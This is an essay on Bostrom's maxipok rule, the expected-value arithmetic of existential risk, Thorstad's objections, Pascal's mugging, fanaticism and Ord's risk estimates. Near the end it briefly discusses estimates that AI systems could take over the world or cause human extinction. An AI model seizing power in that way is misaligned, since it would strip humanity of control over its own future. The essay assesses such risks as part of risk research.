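# Maxipok, existential catastrophe and the charge of Pascal's mugging

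## Bostrom's maxipok rule and the calculation behind it

Maxipok is a rule of thumb that people who want to benefit humanity as a whole should do whatever gives it the best chance of avoiding an existential catastrophe. Such a catastrophe is either human extinction or the permanent and drastic destruction of humanity's potential for good future development. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, then at the University of Oxford, set out the main argument for the rule in 2013, and Toby Ord argued for similar caution in *The Precipice* (2020). Bostrom multiplies a small change in the probability of catastrophe by the enormous number of lives that could follow if humanity survives. Critics reply that a person who reasons this way could be exploited by any stranger who makes an extravagant enough claim, a problem philosophers call Pascal's mugging.

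### Expected value and the loss of the future

The expected value of an action is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. If a $600 bicycle has a 10% chance of being stolen this year, the owner's expected loss is $60. A lock that lowers the chance to 4% lowers the expected loss to $24, so the lock is worth $36 a year, even though it will make no difference in most years.

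*Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) applies the same reasoning to threats that nobody has statistics for. Bostrom uses "probability" to mean roughly the confidence that an ideally reasonable observer would have given the current evidence. An empty cave is therefore unsafe for a traveller who cannot tell whether a hungry lion lives there. Bostrom thinks most of the danger comes from future technology, which humanity has no record of surviving.

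Bostrom adds that a reassuring analysis may itself be wrong. Suppose experts put the probability of some disaster at one in a billion. If there is one chance in a thousand that their analysis has a serious flaw, and one chance in a thousand of the disaster if it does, the overall risk is about one in a million, a thousand times the experts' figure. Bostrom reports that estimates of 10–20% for total existential risk this century are fairly typical, but warns that they depend heavily on subjective judgment. Ord's estimate is one in six.

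Bostrom borrows a comparison from the philosopher Derek Parfit to show how large the loss would be. In 1984, Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He held that the difference between the two wars is far greater than the difference between peace and the first war, though he believed most people think the opposite. Civilization began only a few thousand years ago and the Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion, so the death of the last 1% could also prevent almost all of civilized history.

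Bostrom divides existential catastrophes into four classes, one of which is extinction. Humanity might instead survive but stagnate forever, well short of the technology it could have had. It might reach that technology in a way that is dismally and irremediably flawed, or reach it with good prospects and then ruin them. Bostrom uses "humanity" to mean all intelligent life that originates on Earth, so it need not be a catastrophe if humans evolve into something else.

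### The 2013 calculation

Bostrom starts by assuming that a person's life usually has significant positive value, that two similar lives have twice the value of one, and that a life's value doesn't depend on when it takes place or whether the person already exists. Someone who counts only the interests of people now alive would reject the last assumption, and therefore most of the calculation.

Next comes the size of the future. If a billion people can live on Earth sustainably for a billion years, the total is 10^18 years of life, or 10^16 lives of a hundred years each. Bostrom then considers a reduction in existential risk of one millionth of one percentage point. One percentage point is 10^-2 and a millionth of it is 10^-8, so the expected gain is

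10^-8 × 10^16 = 10^8 lives.

That is a hundred million lives or, as Bostrom puts it, a hundred times the value of a million lives. He calls this the most conservative of his estimates because it leaves out space settlement and minds that run on computers.

In a second example, Bostrom estimates that a technologically mature civilization could produce at least 10^54 years of subjective experience, equal to 10^52 lives of ordinary length. He gives this estimate only a 1% chance of being correct, which leaves 10^50 lives in expectation. Reducing existential risk by one billionth of one billionth of one percentage point, or 10^-20, would then be worth 10^30 lives. Bostrom instead values it at a hundred billion times a billion lives, which is 10^20. His premises support a figure ten billion times larger, but the error doesn't weaken his argument, because 10^20 lives would already outweigh any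 ordinary good.

### From the calculation to the rule

Bostrom concludes that lowering existential risk should be a dominant consideration for anyone who acts out of an impersonal concern for humankind. He proposes that such people maximize the probability of an "OK outcome", which he defines as any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. The name maxipok abbreviates that instruction.

Bostrom describes maxipok as "at best" a rule of thumb, without absolute validity, because there are moral ends other than preventing existential catastrophe. It applies to impersonal altruism, so it does not settle what a person owes a sick parent or a creditor. He intends it to help set priorities, because altruism is scarce and he does not want people to use it on projects that feel good but achieve little.

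Maxipok is also simpler than the expected-value reasoning behind it. Maximizing expected value means weighing every possible future by how good it is, while maxipok sorts futures into two groups and counts only the probability of ending up in the better one. This is a safe shortcut if the differences among OK outcomes are small compared with the gap between an OK outcome and a catastrophe. That could be true, for instance, if futures tend to be either very good or nearly worthless.

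Bostrom distinguishes maxipok from maximin, the rule of choosing the action whose worst possible outcome is least bad, regardless of probability. Humanity can never eliminate existential risk. In Bostrom's example, a change in the vacuum of space, triggered in a remote galaxy a billion years ago, might destroy the Earth at any moment. Extinction is therefore a possible outcome of every action. A follower of maximin would have to choose the best action on the assumption that extinction is about to happen, which would be to start partying. Bostrom finds this implausible. Under maxipok, a policy that halves the chance of extinction is better than one that leaves it unchanged, even though the worst case is the same.

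### Thorstad's objection: which risk goes down?

The philosopher David Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, grants Bostrom's theory of value for the sake of argument and attacks the model of the future. His main point is that existential risk recurs. Period risk is the chance of catastrophe in one period, such as a century. Cumulative risk is the chance of at least one catastrophe over the whole future. If the period risk is r in each of N centuries, the cumulative risk is

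1 − (1 − r)^N.

If the risk of existential catastrophe stays at 20% per century, humanity has an 80% chance of surviving one century, an 11% chance of surviving ten, and about a one in five billion chance of surviving a hundred.

Bostrom's multiplication is valid only for a reduction in cumulative risk, the chance that a catastrophe ever happens. Reducing that chance by 10^-8 adds 10^-8 to the chance that humanity survives the full billion years. But people alive today mostly affect the risk in their own century and perhaps the next few, and even if they avert a catastrophe now, another may come in the next century.

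Thorstad then asks how safe each century would have to be. A billion years is ten million centuries. For humanity to have even a 10^-8 chance of surviving them all, the risk per century, r, must satisfy (1 − r)^10,000,000 = 10^-8, which makes r about 1.8 × 10^-6. (The working paper gives 1.6 × 10^-6, which corresponds to a survival chance of about 10^-7. The argument is the same with either number.) This is roughly a hundred thousand times lower than the 15–20% risk that many longtermists, people who give great weight to the far future, assign to the present century. So a reduction in cumulative risk that looks tiny may require a very large fall in risk per century.

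The effect on the value of an intervention is easiest to see in a model that Thorstad (2023), in *High risk, low reward*, takes over from Ord. Every century has the same value v and the same risk r, and every catastrophe is an extinction. Someone lowers the risk in this century alone by an absolute amount f. If r is 20%, a humanity that survives this century can expect 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + … = 5 centuries in all, counting the present one. The general formula for the gain is fv/r. A billion people with hundred-year lives make 10^9 lives per century, so Bostrom's cut of 10^-8 buys

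10^-8 × 5 × 10^9 = 50 lives.

If the risk instead falls to zero after this century, the same cut yields the full 10^8. The table shows the model's results for some cases in between.

| Risk per century after this one | Expected lives gained by a 10^-8 cut in this century's risk |
|---|---|
| 20% | 50 |
| 1% | 1,000 |
| 0.1% | 10,000 |
| One in a million | about 10 million |
| Zero | 100 million |

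Thorstad cites an estimate by the charity evaluator GiveWell that $5,000 spent on bed nets could save a life from malaria. At that price, a donor who maximizes expected value should pay up to $250,000 for the cut in the top row of the table and up to $500 billion for the one in the bottom row. The two rows assume the same ethics and the same intervention, and differ only in their forecast for later centuries.

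In this model, a given absolute cut in existential risk is worth less when the risk is high and lasting, because those who escape one catastrophe soon meet another. The cut is worth a hundred times more at a risk of 0.2% per century than at 20%. This undercuts the common argument that existential risk deserves attention because it is high. The problem remains even if later centuries are more valuable. When Thorstad lets the value of a century rise with the square of its distance from the present, cutting a 20% risk by a tenth, to 18%, is still worth only 4.5 times the present century, while cutting a 0.02% risk by a tenth is worth five million times the present century.

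Thorstad tests the objection on a published estimate. In 2017 the biosecurity researchers Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie considered a $250 billion programme that lowers the risk of biological extinction by 1% of its starting level. They assumed a population of ten billion for a million years. On their highest estimate of the threat, 2% per century, the programme costs about 13 cents per year of life saved. If existential risk from all sources is 20% per century, as Thorstad assumes, the cost rises to $50. If the programme lowers biological risk only in the present century, the cost is $250. Thorstad's benchmark for global health charities is about $100, so on these assumptions the programme goes from being far more cost-effective than those charities to less cost-effective.

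Thorstad's remaining objection is that Bostrom uses the number of people the Earth could support, rather than the number likely to live, which is what demographers estimate. Fertility is already below replacement in most developed countries, and Thorstad cites a projection by Mike Geruso and Dean Spears that there will be no more than about thirty billion future births if the trend continues. With thirty billion future lives instead of 10^16, a cut of 10^-8 in existential risk is worth 300 lives, even if no other danger ever arises.

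Thorstad finds a smaller effect in a far more optimistic model by the philosopher Christian Tarsney, in which humanity spreads among the stars at a tenth of the speed of light. In this model, a million dollars spent on preventing extinction does more good than a million spent on global health if extinction risk is below about 1.3% per century. If settlers stay on each planet for a thousand years before moving on, as Thorstad supposes, the threshold drops to about 0.15%. The population argument is strongest against the Earth-bound estimate. Extending current fertility trends over millions of years is at least as speculative as assuming a steady billion people.

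### How likely is lasting safety?

The obvious way to restore Bostrom's large numbers is to suppose that risk is high now and will soon fall to a permanently low level. Thorstad calls this the time of perils hypothesis, after a passage by the astronomer Carl Sagan, who imagined that civilizations acquire the power to destroy themselves and either learn to control it or perish. Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, argues that the dangerous period has to be short and the risk after it very low. In Bostrom's case, suppose the risk is 20% per century during the dangerous period and zero afterwards. A cut of 10^-8 in this century's risk then saves about 13 million lives in expectation if the period lasts ten centuries, but only about 1,800 if it lasts fifty.

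Thorstad thinks the hypothesis is probably false, but his critics answer that it need not be probable. In a forum comment on *Three mistakes*, Toby Ord accepts that survival for a billion years requires a very low risk in each period, but points out that the intervention itself does not have to cause the low risk. Bostrom's argument needs only some chance, "say 1 in 1 million", that risk will fall that far, and Ord's own estimate is much higher. Ord cites the nautilus, whose lineage has lasted 500 million years, as evidence that such low risk occurs in nature. The example is weak support for a forecast about humans, because a few very old lineages would survive by luck among the many that died out, and because humans build weapons and nautiluses do not.

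Ord is right about the logic, but a one-in-a-million chance of complete safety after this century is too low to support the Earth-bound figure. At that chance, and if risk otherwise stays at 20%, cutting this century's risk by 10^-8 saves about 150 lives in expectation, with 100 from the safe future and 50 from the dangerous one. To raise the chance of surviving the full billion years by 10^-8, people would have to lower this century's risk by one percentage point. If the chance of lasting safety is one in ten, however, the 10^-8 cut saves ten million lives.

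Ord also objects to the word "mistakes". Parfit used the phrase "mistakes in moral mathematics" for errors in moral reasoning itself, such as how to divide responsibility for a shared result. Ord says that Thorstad disputes none of Bostrom's moral arithmetic and only prefers other assumptions about risk and population. Thorstad's text supports Ord here, since he describes Bostrom's claim as misleading and "not strictly speaking false". Another participant in the discussion asked why assuming that risk stays high should be more contentious than assuming that it falls, and took this to be the central disagreement.

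In *Extinction risk and longtermism*, the political theorist Matthew Rendall gives reasons to expect a fall in extinction risk, or at least not to rule one out. Some dangers, such as nuclear war, recur every year, but others may come only once. Superintelligent AI might kill everyone when it arrives, but if people survive the transition, the danger may not persist. Rendall also doubts that anyone should be sure of a single constant rate. The *Stern Review*, a British report on the economics of climate change, used an extinction risk of 0.1% per year, which leaves less than one chance in 22,000 of surviving ten thousand years. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng thinks that rate is at least ten times too high. Someone who finds 0.1% and 0.01% equally credible should put the chance of surviving ten thousand years at about 18%, nearly all of it from the lower rate. Using the average of the two rates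 would give only 0.4%, so taking account of uncertainty about the rate raises the estimated chance of a long future.

Rendall puts the chance that something will secure humanity's long-term survival at five or ten percent. When a reader asked why not 0.5% or 50%, he replied that the figure was a subjective judgement. In *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2025) similarly assumes a 10% chance that near-zero risk is achievable at all, and a 10% chance that humanity, having escaped one catastrophe, achieves it before another strikes. These assumptions reduce the value of preventing the first catastrophe by a factor of a hundred. Bostrom's smaller example would still yield a million lives, and the reduction hardly matters in the larger one. Bentham's Bulldog argues that a critic can bring the expected value down to an ordinary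 size only by being nearly certain that the probability of a vast future shrinks about as fast as its value grows.

Thorstad calls this style of reply the "nontrivial probability gambit". In *Epistemics (Part 10)*, on his blog Reflective Altruism, he quotes a version by the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell, who holds that even a 1% chance of extremely high stakes makes the stakes high in expectation. Thorstad answers that this does not directly contest his two complaints, that the longtermists' claims are initially implausible and that the evidence for them is insufficient. If a claim has both defects, the lack of a refutation is not enough reason to give it a probability of 1%.

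Thorstad does not offer a probability of his own. In a later forum comment, he explains that his papers do not contain adequate grounds for one, and that academic readers would rightly object if he supplied it. He adds that in the submitted draft of the paper on mistakes, his introduction called the value of reducing existential risk "far from astronomical" under many assumptions. After a referee asked for something stronger, he wrote in the published version that short-term interventions would be more valuable under many assumptions.

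His reticence is reasonable in a journal article, but it leaves the dispute open where the arithmetic is most sensitive. In the Earth-bound example, the safe future contributes more than the dangerous one once the probability of lasting safety exceeds one in two million. Thorstad's arguments give good reason to doubt that safety is likely, but they do not show that its probability is that low. Even if the probability is one in a thousand, cutting existential risk by 10^-8 still saves a hundred thousand expected lives. Bostrom's figure of a hundred million requires near certainty that safety will follow this century.

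Ord suggests that a better criticism would question how the estimates are used rather than the estimates themselves. He writes that the averages may be about right but get much of their size from the extreme tail of the distribution, from futures that will probably never happen. When that is so, he thinks there is "a decent case" against comparing prospects by their expected value at all.

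## Pascal's mugging and the charge against existential risk reduction

A well-known example illustrates Ord's worry about averages that depend on very improbable futures. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about artificial intelligence and rationality, named it in *Pascal's Mugging* (2007). A stranger demands five dollars and threatens, if refused, to use magic powers to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people. The arrows are mathematical notation for enormous numbers. 3^^3 is about 7.6 trillion, 3^^^3 is a tower of exponents with that many threes, and 3^^^^3 is far larger.

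Yudkowsky's concern was that a short sentence can name an enormous number. On a formal version of Occam's razor, a hypothesis loses probability as its description gets longer. Raising the number of victims from one to 3^^^^3 hardly lengthens the threat, so the stakes grow much faster than the probability shrinks. Most people would laugh at the stranger, but a computer program that followed the rule strictly would pay. Yudkowsky thought paying was wrong but admitted he could not satisfactorily explain why.

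### The wallet and the wager

*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) turns the problem into a dialogue between the mathematician Blaise Pascal and a mugger who has forgotten his gun. The mugger offers to come back tomorrow with ten times the contents of Pascal's wallet. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger will keep his word at one in a thousand, so the mugger raises the offer to 2,000 times the wallet's contents. Pascal sensibly replies that the larger promise is less credible, since he doubts the man has that much money.

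The mugger then claims to be a magician from the Seventh Dimension who can supply any finite amount of happiness. He asks how likely it is that he will keep any promise he makes tonight, however extravagant. Pascal says one in ten quadrillion, or 10^-16. He has now fixed the probability before hearing the promise, and he does not lower it afterwards. The wallet is worth one happy day to him, and the mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion extra happy days, or 10^18, in return. Pascal's expected gain is

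10^-16 × 10^18 − 1 = 99 days,

and he hands over the wallet.

The calculation assumes that Pascal places no upper limit on value, since he thinks two happy days are exactly twice as good as one, however many he already has. It also assumes that he is not averse to risk and does not discount the future, though the mugger remarks that these last two attitudes merely make things easier. The mugger claims to offer utility itself, the measure of how much an outcome is worth to Pascal, so he can make up for some caution or impatience by promising more. His argument would fail if value had an upper limit, if the probability of his delivering the reward fell as fast as the promised reward grew, or if Pascal were equally likely to get the same reward by keeping his wallet.

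Pascal's wager, the historical Pascal's argument for committing oneself to God, uses an infinite reward instead. Any positive probability multiplied by infinity is infinity, so the argument seems to work however small that probability is. Hájek and Jackson explain in *Pascalian Expectations and Explorations* that this proves too much. Someone who tosses a coin to decide whether to commit also has an infinite expected reward, as does someone who leaves the decision to a lottery with a million tickets. Classical versions of expected utility theory don't allow infinite values. When Pascal begins to raise doubts about infinity in Bostrom's dialogue, the mugger assures him that his own powers are strictly finite.

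### A pint of beer to save humanity

Bostrom's mugger needs magic. The philosopher Dylan Balfour, in *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, replaces him with one who relies on the literature about existential risk. A stranger in a pub tells a descendant of Pascal that a secret organisation is about to release a plague that will kill everyone. The brewery that makes Pascal's beer also develops vaccines, and it is £2 short on its electricity bill, so the price of one more pint could save humanity. Pascal gives the plague a probability of one in a billion. Supposing that it is real, he gives the story about the brewery one in a million. If 10^16 future lives are at stake, as in Bostrom's Earth-bound estimate, buying the stranger a pint is worth

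10^-9 × 10^-6 × 10^16 = 10 lives.

Pascal objects that humanity may die out later anyway, and puts the chance of that at 99%. The pint is still worth 0.1 lives. At the dialogue's 20,000 days to a life, that makes 2,000 days. (Balfour's mugger says 200, which is a slip.)

Pascal's objection is a mild form of Thorstad's. If existential risk stays at 20% per century, averting the plague saves only 5 × 10^9 lives, and the pint is worth five millionths of a life. At $5,000 per life saved with bed nets, that is about two and a half cents, so Pascal should keep his money. But he has to be very confident that the risk will stay that high. If he thinks there is even a 1 in 20,000 chance of lasting safety after this century, the pint is worth $2.50.

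The mugger warns Pascal that the future of humanity will go on mugging him for the rest of his life, because every act has some minute chance of contributing to extinction. The road to one shop passes an important diplomatic building, where Pascal might crash into an envoy about to conclude a treaty against nuclear war. Pascal replies that the other shop's bright orange packaging might one day make a political leader more impulsive. The mugger denies that the two risks are exactly equal. With 10^16 lives at stake, a difference of 10^-16 in the probability of extinction is worth one life in expectation, far more than any difference in the groceries. Pascal would have to judge everything he does by its effect on the risk of extinction, and might even have to commit murder.

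This second step is less convincing than the first. The calculation uses Pascal's own probabilities, so if he has no idea which shop is more dangerous, he can treat them as equally dangerous. Someone this worried about extinction would also do more good by working on pandemics than by comparing routes to the shops. Still, Pascal will often have faint evidence that one shop is more dangerous, and Balfour is right that a faint difference is enough for a strict maximizer.

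### One person's share of a larger effort

The £2 would probably do more good in pandemic prevention too, but by a smaller margin than one might expect. On Millett and Snyder-Beattie's highest estimate of the threat, their $250 billion programme would lower the chance of extinction this century by one in 5,000. A donor who gives $2.50 pays for a hundred-billionth of the programme, which lowers the chance by 2 × 10^-15. The stranger in the pub offers a reduction of 10^-15 for roughly the same price. If the small probability is enough to make the pint a bad bargain, it also rules out the donation.

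Defenders of existential risk reduction reply that the relevant probability is that of the whole effort. In *If elections aren't a Pascal's mugging, existential risk shouldn't be either*, Robert Wiblin compares existential risk reduction with political campaigning. He estimates that a volunteer in a US presidential campaign has between a 1 in 100,000 and a 1 in 10 million chance of changing the result, and says he has never heard anyone dismiss campaigning for that reason alone. He guesses that a talented person who devotes a career to averting a global catastrophe has a chance of success only ten or a hundred times smaller, and the benefit would be much larger. Wiblin sees no point between the two cases at which people should stop trusting expected value.

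A cut-off would also have the odd consequence that whether people should do the same work could depend on whether they decide alone or as a group. Suppose people should ignore any chance below one in a million, and each of a hundred volunteers has one chance in ten million of averting a catastrophe. Each volunteer, deciding alone, should stay at home. Together they have about one chance in 100,000, so as a group they should do the work.

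Yudkowsky draws the same line as Wiblin. In any large project that either succeeds or fails, an extra dollar has only a tiny chance of deciding the outcome. He thinks the reasoning becomes Pascalian when the entire route to a good outcome is wildly improbable and someone uses the size of the prize to end the discussion.

This is a good answer for substantial dangers that the combined effort has a fair chance of reducing. It doesn't apply to Bostrom's mugger, because Pascal has no larger effort to join and the total chance that the man is an honest magician is 10^-16. It doesn't apply to the pint either, since the plague has a probability of one in a billion however many people buy beer. The reply covers Bostrom's own example of a 10^-20 cut in existential risk if that cut is a small part of a promising programme, but not if it is all that the programme could ever achieve.

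A related reply appeals to ordinary safety work. Airlines train pilots to handle an engine failure just after take-off, although few will ever face one, and astronomers look for large asteroids, although the chance of a devastating impact this century is around one in a million or lower. Most people think these precautions are prudent, so a chance of one in a million is not too small to act on. Even a lower cut-off for ignoring risks would have a problem, because people can divide a large risk into parts that each fall below it. For example, someone who crosses the road once without looking will almost certainly survive, but doing so for a lifetime is dangerous.

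We can infer little from these examples about a probability of 10^-16, which is ten billion times smaller. They also rest on better evidence. Engineers have records of engine failures and astronomers have counts of asteroids, whereas Balfour's Pascal makes up his two numbers at the bar.

### Estimates with little evidence behind them

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argues in *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011) that people should heavily discount estimates of this kind. A restaurant with 200 reviews averaging 4.75 stars is a better bet than one with three reviews averaging five, because three reviews are too few to move a sensible diner far from the assumption that an unfamiliar restaurant is about average.

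Karnofsky treats estimates of the good an action will do in the same way. Take a scale on which the average action scores 0 and the standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, is 1. Someone estimates the value of a particular action at X, but so roughly that the standard deviation of the error is also X. If actions and errors both follow the bell curve, Bayes's rule weights the average and the estimate by their reliability, and the action's expected value is

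X / (X² + 1).

A mugger's offer is then worth less the more he promises. A claim of 1 counts as 0.5, a claim of 10 as about 0.1, and a claim of 1,000 as about 0.001.

The formula depends on both assumptions. If the error stayed at 10 however large the claim, the adjusted value would be X/101, and a large enough claim would again outweigh the alternatives. Starting with a bell curve also means assuming that enormously valuable actions are almost impossible, so someone who thinks that a few actions do thousands of times more good than the average should not start with one. Karnofsky has more confidence in his intuitions than in the framework. He has also said that the adjustment rules out only those existential risk charities that rely on the size of the stakes and make no strong case that they can have an effect.

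In *Planning for Pascal's Mugging*, the philosopher Jeffrey Sanford Russell (2022) tests a related correction in a sequel to Bostrom's dialogue. Pascal expects to meet more muggers and knows that he is bad at judging tiny probabilities. Half the muggers have a 10^-16 chance of being honest and half a 10^-20 chance, but he cannot tell them apart, so his best estimate for any of them is the average, about 5 × 10^-17.

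Each mugger asks Pascal for his probability estimate and offers what looks like a 50% profit. If his estimate is 10^-16, the mugger offers 1.5 × 10^16 days. At the average probability, that offer is worth only 0.75 days, so Pascal should refuse. If his estimate is 10^-20, the mugger has to offer 1.5 × 10^20 days, which are worth about 7,500 days at the average probability. Pascal should therefore refuse the muggers who seem more honest and pay those who seem less honest. Even the sensible part of this plan, the refusals, fails when muggers make better offers, because the correction divides an offer's value by some finite number and a mugger can always multiply his promise by a larger one.

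Pascal could instead argue, as he did at first, that larger promises are less credible. In *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, Hiller and Hasan (2023) have him announce in advance a probability roughly inversely proportional to the number of days offered. The mugger replies that whenever he promises x days, 2^x colleagues will silently promise the same, so the expected reward again has no limit. Pascal can escape by choosing a formula in which the probability falls faster, but his only reason for choosing it is that it keeps him from losing his money.

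Hiller and Hasan's own solution is that many other muggers are possible, including some who would reward Pascal for refusing. They argue that Pascal notices the possibility of a reward for paying only because someone has mentioned it, and that the unmentioned possibilities of a reward for refusing cancel it out. However, this works only if the probabilities of a reward are almost equal whether he pays or refuses. Suppose that Pascal's chance of receiving 10^18 days is 10^-16 if he pays and 1% lower if he refuses. The difference of 10^-18 is still worth one day in expectation, as much as the wallet is worth, and a bigger offer would require the probabilities to be even closer. A man who has promised a reward for payment is presumably at least slightly more likely to give one than an imaginary stranger is to reward refusal. The solution doesn't undermine serious work on existential risk, because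 the evidence that preventing pandemics makes extinction less likely is not matched by comparable evidence that it makes extinction more likely.

### What it costs to reject fanaticism

Several of these replies still fail if the offer is large enough, because expected value with no upper limit implies fanaticism, the view that for any certain good, some arbitrarily small chance of a large enough good is better. Hájek and Jackson give the example of a donation that is certain to save 1,000 people from malaria. A fanatic must prefer a one-in-10,000 chance of some larger good. Saving a billion lives would be large enough, since the expected number saved is 100,000.

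*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) shows that this is hard to avoid, even though many people find it absurd. In the paper's example, a dying person has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket with a 99.9% chance of giving ten years, then offers further trades that each multiply the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. Each trade looks good, but after 50,000 of them the person holds a ticket for 10^50,000 years that has less than one chance in 10^21 of working, and dies that night.

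Larger cuts in probability lead to a tiny chance in fewer trades. If it is always an improvement to cut a probability by 1% in exchange for a vastly larger payoff, 3,000 trades lead from certainty to a chance of 0.99^3000, or about 8 × 10^-14. If the payoff is a number of lives saved, turning down a trade seems even harder to justify.

One way to avoid Pascal's mugging is to cap the value of outcomes, so that beyond some point ten times as many years or lives are hardly better. If no outcome can be worth more than ten billion lives, Balfour's pint is worth at most a hundred-thousandth of a life. But the same cap lowers the value of Bostrom's 10^-8 reduction in existential risk from a hundred million lives to at most 100.

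Beckstead and Thomas object that a ceiling on value makes the value of helping people depend on events that have nothing to do with them. If enough good things happened long ago in remote galaxies, the universe is already near the ceiling, and lifting hundreds of millions of people out of poverty would add almost no value. They find a limit on badness even less plausible, since another year of misery doesn't seem to matter less when there have already been many others.

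The philosopher Bradley Monton would treat sufficiently small probabilities as zero, a policy that the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli proposed in a letter of 1714. Monton argues that Pascal cannot protect himself by assigning a small positive probability, because a large enough reward would outweigh it. The policy stops both muggers if the cut-off is high enough. But if the cut-off is one in ten billion and each trade lowers the probability by 1%, a person will accept 2,291 trades, giving up a certain good for a chance of just over one in ten billion, and then refuse the next trade whatever it offers. A much higher cut-off would avoid this, but would also exclude some ordinary safety work.

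The policy also depends on how people describe outcomes. Ten more years of happy life could unfold in countless slightly different ways, each with a probability below the cut-off, and someone who listed them separately would ignore them all. Beckstead and Thomas avoid this problem by ignoring only the best and worst extremes of the range of outcomes, except to break ties. Even then, a tiny fall in probability at the edge of the range can outweigh any increase in the payoff. Hájek and Jackson also report the philosopher Petra Kosonen's argument that people who discount small probabilities will accept a series of bets that is certain to lose them money.

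Another option is to give up transitivity, the principle that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. Each ticket could then be better than the one before without the last being better than the first. But a person with such preferences has no stable choice. They would pay a little for each new ticket and then pay again to get the first one back.

In *Expected value theory is fanatical, but that's a good thing*, Hayden Wilkinson argues for accepting fanaticism because the alternatives are worse. His test case is a choice between saving one life for certain and funding speculative research that has a tiny chance of bringing arbitrarily many blissful lives into existence. Expected value theory favours the research.

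The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of Wilkinson's defence of fanaticism argues that rejecting fanaticism has an implausible consequence. If someone rejects it but agrees that multiplying every payoff by the same number should not change which option is better, they must sometimes prefer a minuscule benefit to a vast one because the minuscule one is very slightly more likely. Their choice may then depend on differences in probability that nobody could measure. In *Egyptology and Fanaticism*, Wilkinson also defends a version of the argument about remote events, on which opponents of fanaticism might need to know how life went in ancient Egypt before deciding whom to help today.

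Fanaticism also leads to paradoxes. Beckstead and Thomas argue that a fanatic will value any chance of an infinite reward above every finite good, which brings back Pascal's wager. Another problem arises in the St Petersburg game, where a player tosses a coin until it lands tails and wins 2^n years of life after n heads. Each possible number of heads adds half a year to the expected prize, and the number has no upper limit, so the expected prize is infinite. A fanatic should therefore prefer the game to any fixed number of years, including the number the player will actually win.

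Tarsney (2026), in *Small Probabilities and High Stakes*, takes a position between the two camps. He thinks rationality permits a range of attitudes to extreme risks and rules out only the most comprehensive forms of fanaticism and of its opposite. In practice the range is narrower, because nobody knows how much good and bad the rest of the universe contains. Once we include that uncertainty in every option, the option with the higher expected value will often have at least as good a chance of bringing the universe's total value above any given level. Even someone who dislikes long shots has reason to choose such an option. Tarsney concludes that people must very often go by expected value, even when the probabilities seem small, but may refuse to in sufficiently extreme cases.

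## The Precipice and the precautionary principle

Bostrom's mugger has a one in ten quadrillion chance of keeping his promise. In *The Precipice*, Ord (2020) puts the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at one in six, which would worry even someone who ignores very small probabilities.

### No second chance

People usually learn to manage a danger by suffering from it. Flying became safer partly because investigators studied each crash and engineers corrected the fault. After an existential catastrophe, there may be nobody left to learn from it, and any survivors could not recover what they had lost. Ord concludes that humanity must rely on foresight instead of trial and error and avoid even the first such catastrophe.

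He thinks humanity is ill prepared for this, because its power has grown much faster than its wisdom. In October 1962, during the Cuban Missile Crisis, an American warship dropped depth charges to force the Soviet submarine B-59 to the surface. The submarine's captain did not know whether war had begun and ordered his crew to prepare a nuclear torpedo. The political officer consented, which would have been enough on any of the other three submarines in the group. B-59 happened to carry the commander of the flotilla, Vasili Arkhipov, who refused his consent.

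Ord's first priority is therefore "existential security", a state in which existential risk is low and stays low. Achieving it requires acting against present dangers and building institutions to control later ones. It also requires a lasting fall in risk, which Thorstad doubts. Ord guesses that humanity has about an even chance of avoiding every existential catastrophe, which implies a chance of about 60% if it survives this century.

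The lack of a second chance is a good reason for foresight, but it does not settle how much to spend on it. People can also learn something about the largest disasters from smaller ones. Covid-19 was a warning, though few governments acted on it. In *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk from February 2024, Ord calls later spending on pandemic defence disappointing in Britain and even worse in the United States.

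### One in six

Ord puts the risk from AI at one in ten, from engineered pandemics at one in 30, and from nuclear war and climate change at one in 1,000 each. He attributes much of the remaining risk to unforeseen technologies. He puts all natural risks combined at about one in 10,000.

The evidence is strongest for natural risks. Humans have existed for about 200,000 years, or 2,000 centuries. If nature had a 1% chance of destroying them each century, the probability of surviving this long would be about two in a billion. If the chance were one in 10,000 per century, the probability would be 82%. New technologies have no such record, so Ord relies on judgment. For AI, he estimates roughly an even chance that systems able to outperform people at almost every task will arrive this century, and a one-in-five chance that their arrival leads to existential catastrophe. Multiplying the two gives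 a risk of one in ten.

Ord means his risk estimates to show the right order of magnitude, and warns that they are neither objective nor precise. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, a forum post, adds that readers may still anchor on them too strongly.

Ord gave no new risk estimates in his 2024 talk, because he had rounded the old ones, usually to the nearest factor of ten, and none had changed by that much. He thought the risk from climate change had fallen, because emissions were following a lower path than the worst scenarios and climate scientists had narrowed the likely warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C. He thought nuclear risk had risen because of the invasion of Ukraine, the approaching end of the last arms treaty between the United States and Russia, and the withdrawal of the field's largest funder.

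Ord called the picture for pandemics and AI mixed. Language models learn much about human values from text, and governments had begun to take the danger seriously, but the largest technology companies were now racing one another. He also noted that language models are not inherently agents, though he expected people to turn them into agents, and developers have since done so.

In a July 2026 interview with Wiblin, Ord gave 2038 as his median date for AI systems capable of taking over the world. Someone with that median should put the first factor in Ord's estimate, the chance that such systems arrive this century, well above 50%. If the second factor is still one in five, the risk from AI is closer to 20% than to 10%. It stays at 10% only if the chance of surviving their arrival has improved.

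### How reliable are the numbers?

Other estimates of the risk from AI vary widely. In a 2023 survey, 1,321 AI researchers estimated the probability that AI will cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Their median answer was 5% and their mean 16.2%. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that the middle 90% of the answers ranged from 0% to 70%.

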